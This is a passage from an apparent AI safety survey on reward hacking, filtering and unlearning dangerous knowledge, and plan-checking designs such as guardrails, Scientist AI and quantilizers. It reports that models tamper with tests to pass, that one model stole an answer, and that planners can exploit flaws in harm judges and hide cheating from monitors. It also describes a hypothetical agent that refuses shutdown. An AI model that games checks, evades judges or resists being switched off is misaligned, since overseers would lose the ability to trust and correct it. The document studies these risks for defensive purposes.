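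Zhong and colleagues varied what agents could see while repairing software. Hiding the tests nearly ended successful cheating. When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, their average success on ordinary repairs rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on impossible versions of the tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The feedback seems to have helped with both, although the extra attempts may explain some of the increase.

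*Countdown-Code* comes closest to withholding knowledge of a particular exploit. Its arithmetic puzzle can be solved honestly or by tampering with the files. When the researchers trained eight models by reward alone, only two learned to cheat. They then gave the other six a preliminary round of training on 15,599 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 190 of these (1.2%) were cheats that o4-mini had come up with itself, sometimes when it couldn't find an honest answer.

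After the same reward training as before, most of the models with seven or eight billion parameters now cheated heavily, and one reached a cheating rate of 96%. When the researchers repeated the training on that model without the cheating examples, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the highest honest solve rate in any condition. Llama 3.1 8B never started cheating, even after seeing the examples.

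The reward was identical throughout, so the examples made the difference. They could have taught the models a method of cheating, a willingness to cheat, or both, and there are signs of both. The model that reached 96% cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, whereas one that had discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number, which suggests that the examples taught a method. But on unrelated programming problems, the model that had learned from examples used a different trick, copying expected answers into its code, which suggests that it had also become more willing to cheat. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it.

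Beigi and colleagues tried to remove a trained model's knowledge of how to exploit flawed tests as the model worked. They looked for patterns of internal activity linked to this knowledge and to judging solutions. Subtracting these patterns lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy at ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. When they instead subtracted a pattern linked to coding success, accuracy fell to 44%.

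This is direct evidence that the model's knowledge of its grader contributed to its cheating. The model also failed more tasks in ordinary ways, so the removal wasn't clean, and Beigi and colleagues don't recommend it as a remedy. They also tried closing two of the three loopholes in the tests during training, but the model switched to the third, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its cheating.

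### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

A developer can also keep a subject out of a model by removing documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter had two stages. A keyword search passed every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then checked the rest and restored those it labeled harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the main training data.

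To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

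The ignorance was also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than the computing power.

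O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered them well when the prompt included the summary. These models could still read and reason and lacked only the facts, so supplying the facts in the prompt got around the filter. An agent that can search the web could make up for much of what the filter removed, at least where the facts are public.

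The experiment tested small models on answering questions, not agents pursuing a goal. It shows that a developer can reduce what a model knows without making it less capable in general. It doesn't show how many harmful plans disappear as a result, though a plan that depends on a missing fact should at least be harder to find.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models false biology by training them further on documents in which another language model had deliberately corrupted the facts. The attempts failed, and the extra training often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

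### Removing knowledge after training

Developers more often try to suppress knowledge in a model that already has it. One method, *circuit breaking*, trains the network to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text, but to process harmless text as before. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

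Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles revealed the difference. The models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, although the articles were not about that subject, while the filtered models still lacked it. Circuit breaking had evidently hidden the knowledge without erasing it. A plan that depends on hidden knowledge can therefore become available to a planner again after unrelated training.

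Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering could not do. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood further training together with information in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing it from the training data while trying to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a useful article may contain just one medical sentence. Removing tokens left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing documents left it about as poor as an unfiltered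 model trained with 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

To get back to the level of an unfiltered model, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one treated with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores a method that gathers unwanted knowledge in one part of the network during training so that developers can remove that part. So far the method has worked only on small models and harmless subjects such as Spanish, and the researchers expect that, like data filtering, it will be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing information.

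Filtering training data works much less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments where removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't need precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A tendency to tamper with tests is probably closer to a narrow behaviour, although *Countdown-Code* shows that removing a few examples can sometimes prevent it.

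### Facts that follow from other facts

The main difficulty with withholding a fact from a model is that the model may infer it from the remaining information. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many small clues, none of which revealed the hidden fact by itself, and then asked about the fact directly. The model had to answer without any clues in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

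| Task | Clues in the training data | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from "City 50337" to known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single tosses | How biased the coin is | Rated an 80% bias likelier after training on such a coin than on a 70% one, but often answered wrongly |
| Functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs | The formula | Gave correct definitions of most simple formulas, but struggled with more complex ones |
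| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two unnamed formulas | Which two formulas | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

In the first task, the hidden cities included Paris and Tokyo. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance came close to revealing the answer. Distances to three cities normally fix a point on a map, but the model had to combine them across separate documents and match the result to the geography it had already learned. It could then use the answer when asked what people eat in the hidden city, giving the right food a probability of 57% even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

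The model did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the clues in the prompt instead of training it on them, so it probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than recalling the clues and combining them when it answered. Someone reading the training documents one at a time would not have found these facts in any of them.

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The researchers still doubted that models of the time could piece together dangerous information, because real clues are scattered among irrelevant text and real secrets are more complicated than the name of a city.

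Later work extended the finding but did not settle that doubt. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was trained first on descriptions of invented chatbots, then on examples of one chatbot's behaviour. It could often identify the chatbot, though not for every behaviour, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not do so at all. Models also make such inferences about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to choose risky options and then, when asked, called themselves risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a case in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in the 19th century.

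As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter. The 2024 tests also forbade written reasoning, which current models use routinely. A model that can reason at length doesn't need to have inferred a missing fact during training if it can derive the fact when a task requires it.

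### Where harmful plans can be removed

Whether a developer can remove a harmful plan and keep the useful knowledge around it depends mostly on how the two are connected. Some facts come from experiments. No one can predict from general biology exactly how a particular change will affect a particular virus, so a model that has never read the result would have to guess or run the experiment. Filtering out such results can leave a real gap in what the model knows. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the loss of useful knowledge is modest and falls mostly on neighbouring subjects. Filtering out medical content slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

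An agent can work out other harmful plans from useful knowledge in a step or two. If the water plant's engineers deleted every mention of silencing a sensor, the agent could still figure out how to do it from the knowledge of recalibration it needs.

An agent that knows enough to repair programs also knows nearly all it needs to tamper with their tests. Useful and harmful knowledge overlap even more in cybersecurity, where finding a weakness to fix it takes the same skill as finding one to attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists cybersecurity as a field where it is unclear how much filtering training data can help. There is probably a similar overlap in dealing with people, since an assistant that understands what reassures a worried customer also knows a good deal about how to mislead one.

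An agent can also make up for missing knowledge by trial and error. Two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat without seeing any examples, because they found a method by chance during reward training, which then reinforced it. Filtering is therefore a weaker safeguard where attempts are easy and the agent quickly learns whether they worked, as in programming. Biology also differs from programming here, because an experiment takes a laboratory, materials and time.

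Where filtering works, a model can still use the missing knowledge if the prompt contains it, and this can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted researchers.

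## Whether the same knowledge can be used to reject harmful plans

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge in a model and use it to screen plans. The water plant's finer world model let the planner find the plan to recalibrate the sensor, but it also predicted that the water would stay unsafe for ten hours under that plan. If the engineers add a program that rejects any plan with more than two hours of unsafe water, it will reject recalibration. The planner will then choose to clean the intake, although its objective is still to minimize alarms.

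This check also works on plans that nobody thought to forbid. For example, the two-hour rule blocks running a hose of clean water past the sensor, because the model predicts what will come out of the customers' taps. Better knowledge therefore lets the optimizer find more harmful plans, but also makes them easier to recognize.

Knowledge of people can also help a system reject harmful plans. In METR's tests, o3 knew enough about what the user intended that it could have rejected its own plan to steal an answer, but its choice of plan didn't depend on that knowledge. Whether extra knowledge makes a system more dangerous depends on how the system proposes and judges plans.

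### Constraints and proofs

One design builds the check into the search. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has advocated such a planner since 2022. It proposes a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict the situation after each one, and adjusts the actions to lower a cost. Part of the cost describes the task. The rest consists of guardrails, which designers build in so that learning can't change them. In a strict version, the planner looks for actions that

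minimize C(s₁, …, s_T) subject to g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

Here sₜ is the predicted situation after step t, C is the task objective to be minimized, and g is positive if a situation violates a guardrail. Because the guardrails apply at every step, they also cover harm that occurs before the final step.

LeCun worked on the experiment in which a robot arm planned its movements to match a photograph. A working version of the search therefore exists, but the experiment did not test guardrails.

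David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, a specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the plan meets the specification. At the water plant, the proof might show that the chance of more than two hours of unsafe water is below one in 100,000. The approach rejects any plan without a proof, including plans whose effects are too unpredictable to prove acceptable.

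The proof applies only to the world as the model describes it. If the model omits the fact that a cleaning fluid corrodes old pipes, the plan can be harmful even though the proof is flawless. People also have to write the right specification, just as mathematicians had to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers could probably model a small water plant well enough, but it would be far harder to model a whole city in a way that supported proofs about an agent's effects on its residents.

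### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the predictive model separate from any goal. The proposed system, *Scientist AI*, has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate probabilities. Its training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer.

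It could check another AI system's actions in three steps:

1. It lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule. "Keep the water safe" might refer to recorded alarms, hours of unsafe water or the number of customers who fall ill.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of these interpretations.
3. If that probability exceeds a threshold, it blocks the action.

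Recalibrating the sensor satisfies the first interpretation but not the others, so the system would block it.

The design also distinguishes what people write from what is true. After someone silences the sensor, the plant's log will show the water as safe, and a model trained to imitate logs will predict that entry. The Scientist AI instead treats the entry as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimates whether the water is safe.

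An agent could try to evade the check by making its plan depend on an almost impossible premise. The probability of harm given a premise is the probability of both divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer is consistent with the data. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system reject questions with extremely improbable premises.

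A newer version appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Ordinary code, which people can inspect, handles any pursuit of goals, while a separate predictor estimates the harm of each proposed action. The system compares the odds of harm if it acts with the odds if it does nothing, on a logarithmic scale. If an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is

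ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3,

and the system blocks the action if its threshold is lower than that.

The paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would let serious harm through by underestimating it. The researchers group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share. Then

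P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either number for a real system.

A planner that searches thousands of actions may need only one ordinary mistake by the predictor to get a harmful plan approved. Bengio and colleagues' theorem addresses whether the predictor has dangerous aims of its own, but it doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It also excludes deliberately misleading questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor.

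The full design is still a proposal. The 2026 paper states what converting raw text into claims and facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. As an interim measure, the 2025 paper suggests adapting existing language models to estimate risks. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the finished system might check a software patch before an agent installs it, and recommends combining it with other, partly independent controls.

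### Sampling instead of maximizing

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits harm without having to recognize it. It starts from a trusted source of plans, such as the proposals that the plant's engineers would make, and chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. In the version given in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a plan x above the cut-off has probability

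P(x) / q,

where P(x) is its probability in the trusted source. Plans below the cut-off have probability zero, and those exactly on it share what remains.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 silences the sensor, and q is 10%. The quantilizer has a 0.001/0.1, or 1%, chance of choosing that plan, whereas a planner that always takes the top score chooses it every time. The same limit applies to average costs, and it holds even if nobody knows which plan is harmful. If silencing the sensor does $5 million of damage and the other plans do none, a random proposal costs $5,000 on average, and the quantilizer's choice costs at most $50,000 on average.

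*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but someone who optimizes hard for a flawed measure may end up choosing only among bad ones.

The quantilizer's bound on harm doesn't depend on how many harmful plans the world model can predict. If a better model adds 5,000 harmful plans that the engineers would never propose, the quantilizer never chooses them. But it also misses most of the unusual plans that work. With q at 1%, a quantilizer based on AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves would play the one-in-10,000 move 37 at most 1% of the time. Setting q to 0.01% would let it play the move every time, but it could then also choose an equally rare harmful plan every time.

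Small risks also add up. If each of 100 independent decisions has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The trusted source must itself be safe enough, which is doubtful for a language model that has learned about price-fixing from people.

Developers already do something similar when they take several proposals from a language model and keep the best. With 60 proposals, the chance of choosing any particular plan is at most 60 times its chance of appearing in a single proposal. A plan that appears once in 1,000 proposals would be among the 60 about 6% of the time.

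### Making outside knowledge useless

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent with no incentive to use knowledge of the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types in replies and rewards. It maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. The agent can't affect the outside world before then, and nothing outside can change that episode's rewards afterwards. It would therefore gain nothing by taking over the world, even if it knew exactly how.

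A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and does so less often as the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

An agent might still mistakenly believe that outside events affect its reward. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), shows that the agent eventually learns that outside events don't affect its reward, given an assumption for which the paper offers some empirical support. Learning this removes a reason for the agent to choose harmful plans.

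However, the operator is inside the room, so the agent can still gain reward by misleading them. The agent may earn a high reward for a convincing but dangerous research proposal, which the operator may then carry out after leaving. The room removes any reason for the agent to cause harm outside, but doesn't give it a reason to avoid causing that harm.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

If a planner gets a higher score when a harm checker rates its plan as harmless, that rating becomes part of what the planner optimizes. The planner then searches for plans that get a good rating, including harmful ones that the checker misrates. The plan with the highest predicted score tends to be overrated, and search has repeatedly found flaws in automatic scorers. A thorough search could also find flaws in the harm checker.

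Suppose a panel of experts rates the safety of plans from 0 to 10, and the best honest plan gets a 9. Among all possible long documents, there is probably one that gets a 10 because it confuses or frightens the panel. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough space of options is bound to contain such strategies. It adds that the system's own optimization produces them only once it is powerful enough, so a judge can pass every early test and fail later.

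Even when the goal is as simple as delivering a parcel, a judge deciding whether the parcel has arrived must cope with forged signatures and staged photographs. A cleverer judge can still be unsafe, because a planner that understands how the judge works can target its weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) described all machine-learning systems of its time as vulnerable to inputs designed to make them fail.

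This argument applies most strongly to a planner that searches all possible plans for the highest rating. People rarely plan that way. Someone choosing between five ideas for a day out may misjudge one of them, but nobody designed the ideas to exploit that person's judgment. An agent that aims for safe water, and uses predictions only as a guide, also has a reason to correct a prediction it knows is wrong, whereas an agent that aims for a high safety rating has a reason to exploit the error.

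Considering only five plans doesn't guarantee safety, because an earlier search may have selected them for their high ratings. An agent's aim also doesn't determine what counts as an error, because a plan that the agent rates as an ingenious way to achieve its aim may look like an exploit to the agent's designer.

### Objectives about the plan itself

The objective could also cover how a plan works, as well as what it achieves. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed this idea of Ngo's in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). In Ngo's wording, the system would primarily aim to produce plans with certain properties "that aren't just about outcomes in the world". Examples include deferring to the user and accepting correction. At the water plant, such an objective might favour plans that engineers can understand and stop at any time.

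As Shah paraphrases him, Yudkowsky answers that such systems are possible but hard to build. Their aims tend to weaken the reasoning about consequences that makes plans effective, and the first general AI probably won't have those aims. Yudkowsky cites an example from Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, in which a planner has to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. The planner then also has a reason to stop people from filling the room with fog. The reasoning that removes ordinary obstacles also applies to people who might interfere.

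Yudkowsky expects planning skill to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous ones, but not willingness to accept correction. Shah sees no strong reason to expect either success or failure, and argues that even a partial safeguard can raise the level of intelligence at which a mistake becomes catastrophic. If people carry out the plans themselves, a harmful plan can succeed only if it is complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads.

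Yudkowsky replies that plans powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complicated for people to check. Instructions for building molecular machines, for instance, might fill megabytes. Shah later interpreted this to mean that reading a superintelligence's plan adds no safety, because the superintelligence would have chosen a plan that convinces the reader. This applies the earlier argument about judges to people.

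Shah then asked whether a sufficiently intelligent person could write a plan that helped an alien civilization while respecting its corrections. Soares answered that he could but wouldn't want to, so on this point the two sides agree that knowledge is not the obstacle. Soares also agreed that a powerful system that produced only such plans would mostly solve the problem, but said the hard part is giving it that aim.

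They also discussed an agent that tries to satisfy human preferences but has to infer them from people's behavior. While it is uncertain about those preferences, it has reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. As it learns more, it has less reason to accept correction, and Shah agreed that it would eventually refuse to be switched off. Refusing would be harmless if it had inferred the right preferences, but Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows which starting assumptions would lead it to them.

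Much of the disagreement depends on how hard the system searches for plans. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that would be safe to optimize extremely hard. If less ambitious systems are useful enough, the judge that screens their plans only has to be reliable under a moderate search.

### When judging improves faster than searching

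A judge with a fixed miss rate becomes less reliable as a world model reveals more harmful plans that would outrank the best honest one, just as a proxy that misranks some harmful plans does. The table shows how much a more accurate judge helps, again assuming its mistakes are independent.

| Stage | Harmful plans | Judge's miss rate | Chance that one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
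| Better model, judge ten times as accurate | 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Better model, judge a thousand times as accurate | 5,000 | 0.001% | 4.9% |

As a world model becomes richer, judging plans catches up with searching for them only if the fraction of harmful plans missed falls faster than the number of harmful plans grows. Real mistakes cluster, so correcting one blind spot may block thousands of harmful plans that might otherwise all get through.

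A judge has the best chance of rejecting harmful plans when only a better result can raise the score, as with AlphaEvolve's corrected triangle scorer. No comparable scorer exists for whether a business plan treats people fairly.

The judge also does better if the planner can't keep trying. If the judge misses 1% of harmful plans, a planner that keeps submitting harmful variations has an even chance of getting one accepted within 69 attempts. A developer could stop the agent after a few rejections and have a person investigate. But if one plan in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that catches 99% of harmful plans and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones raises about 50 false alarms for every harmful plan it blocks. Developers would then be tempted to make the judge less strict.

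A judge that uses the planner's world model can detect any harm the model predicts, which would have been enough at the water plant. But if the model is wrong, the planner and the judge make the same mistake. A judge with a different model may catch that mistake but miss harms that only the planner's model can predict.

There is little direct evidence on whether a judge can use the same knowledge to reject harmful plans. AISI cites 2025 work by Baker and others in which some ways of overseeing a coding model led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to spot. Training that penalizes only detected cheating can make a model cheat less or cheat less visibly. This is a reason to keep at least one judge out of training and use it only for checking.

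The Go experiments suggest that extra computation can help the side doing the judging, because a version of KataGo trained against attacks lost far less often to a new adversary when it searched more. But KataGo had also used far more computation in training than the adversary, and it could use the rules of Go to determine exactly what each move would do.
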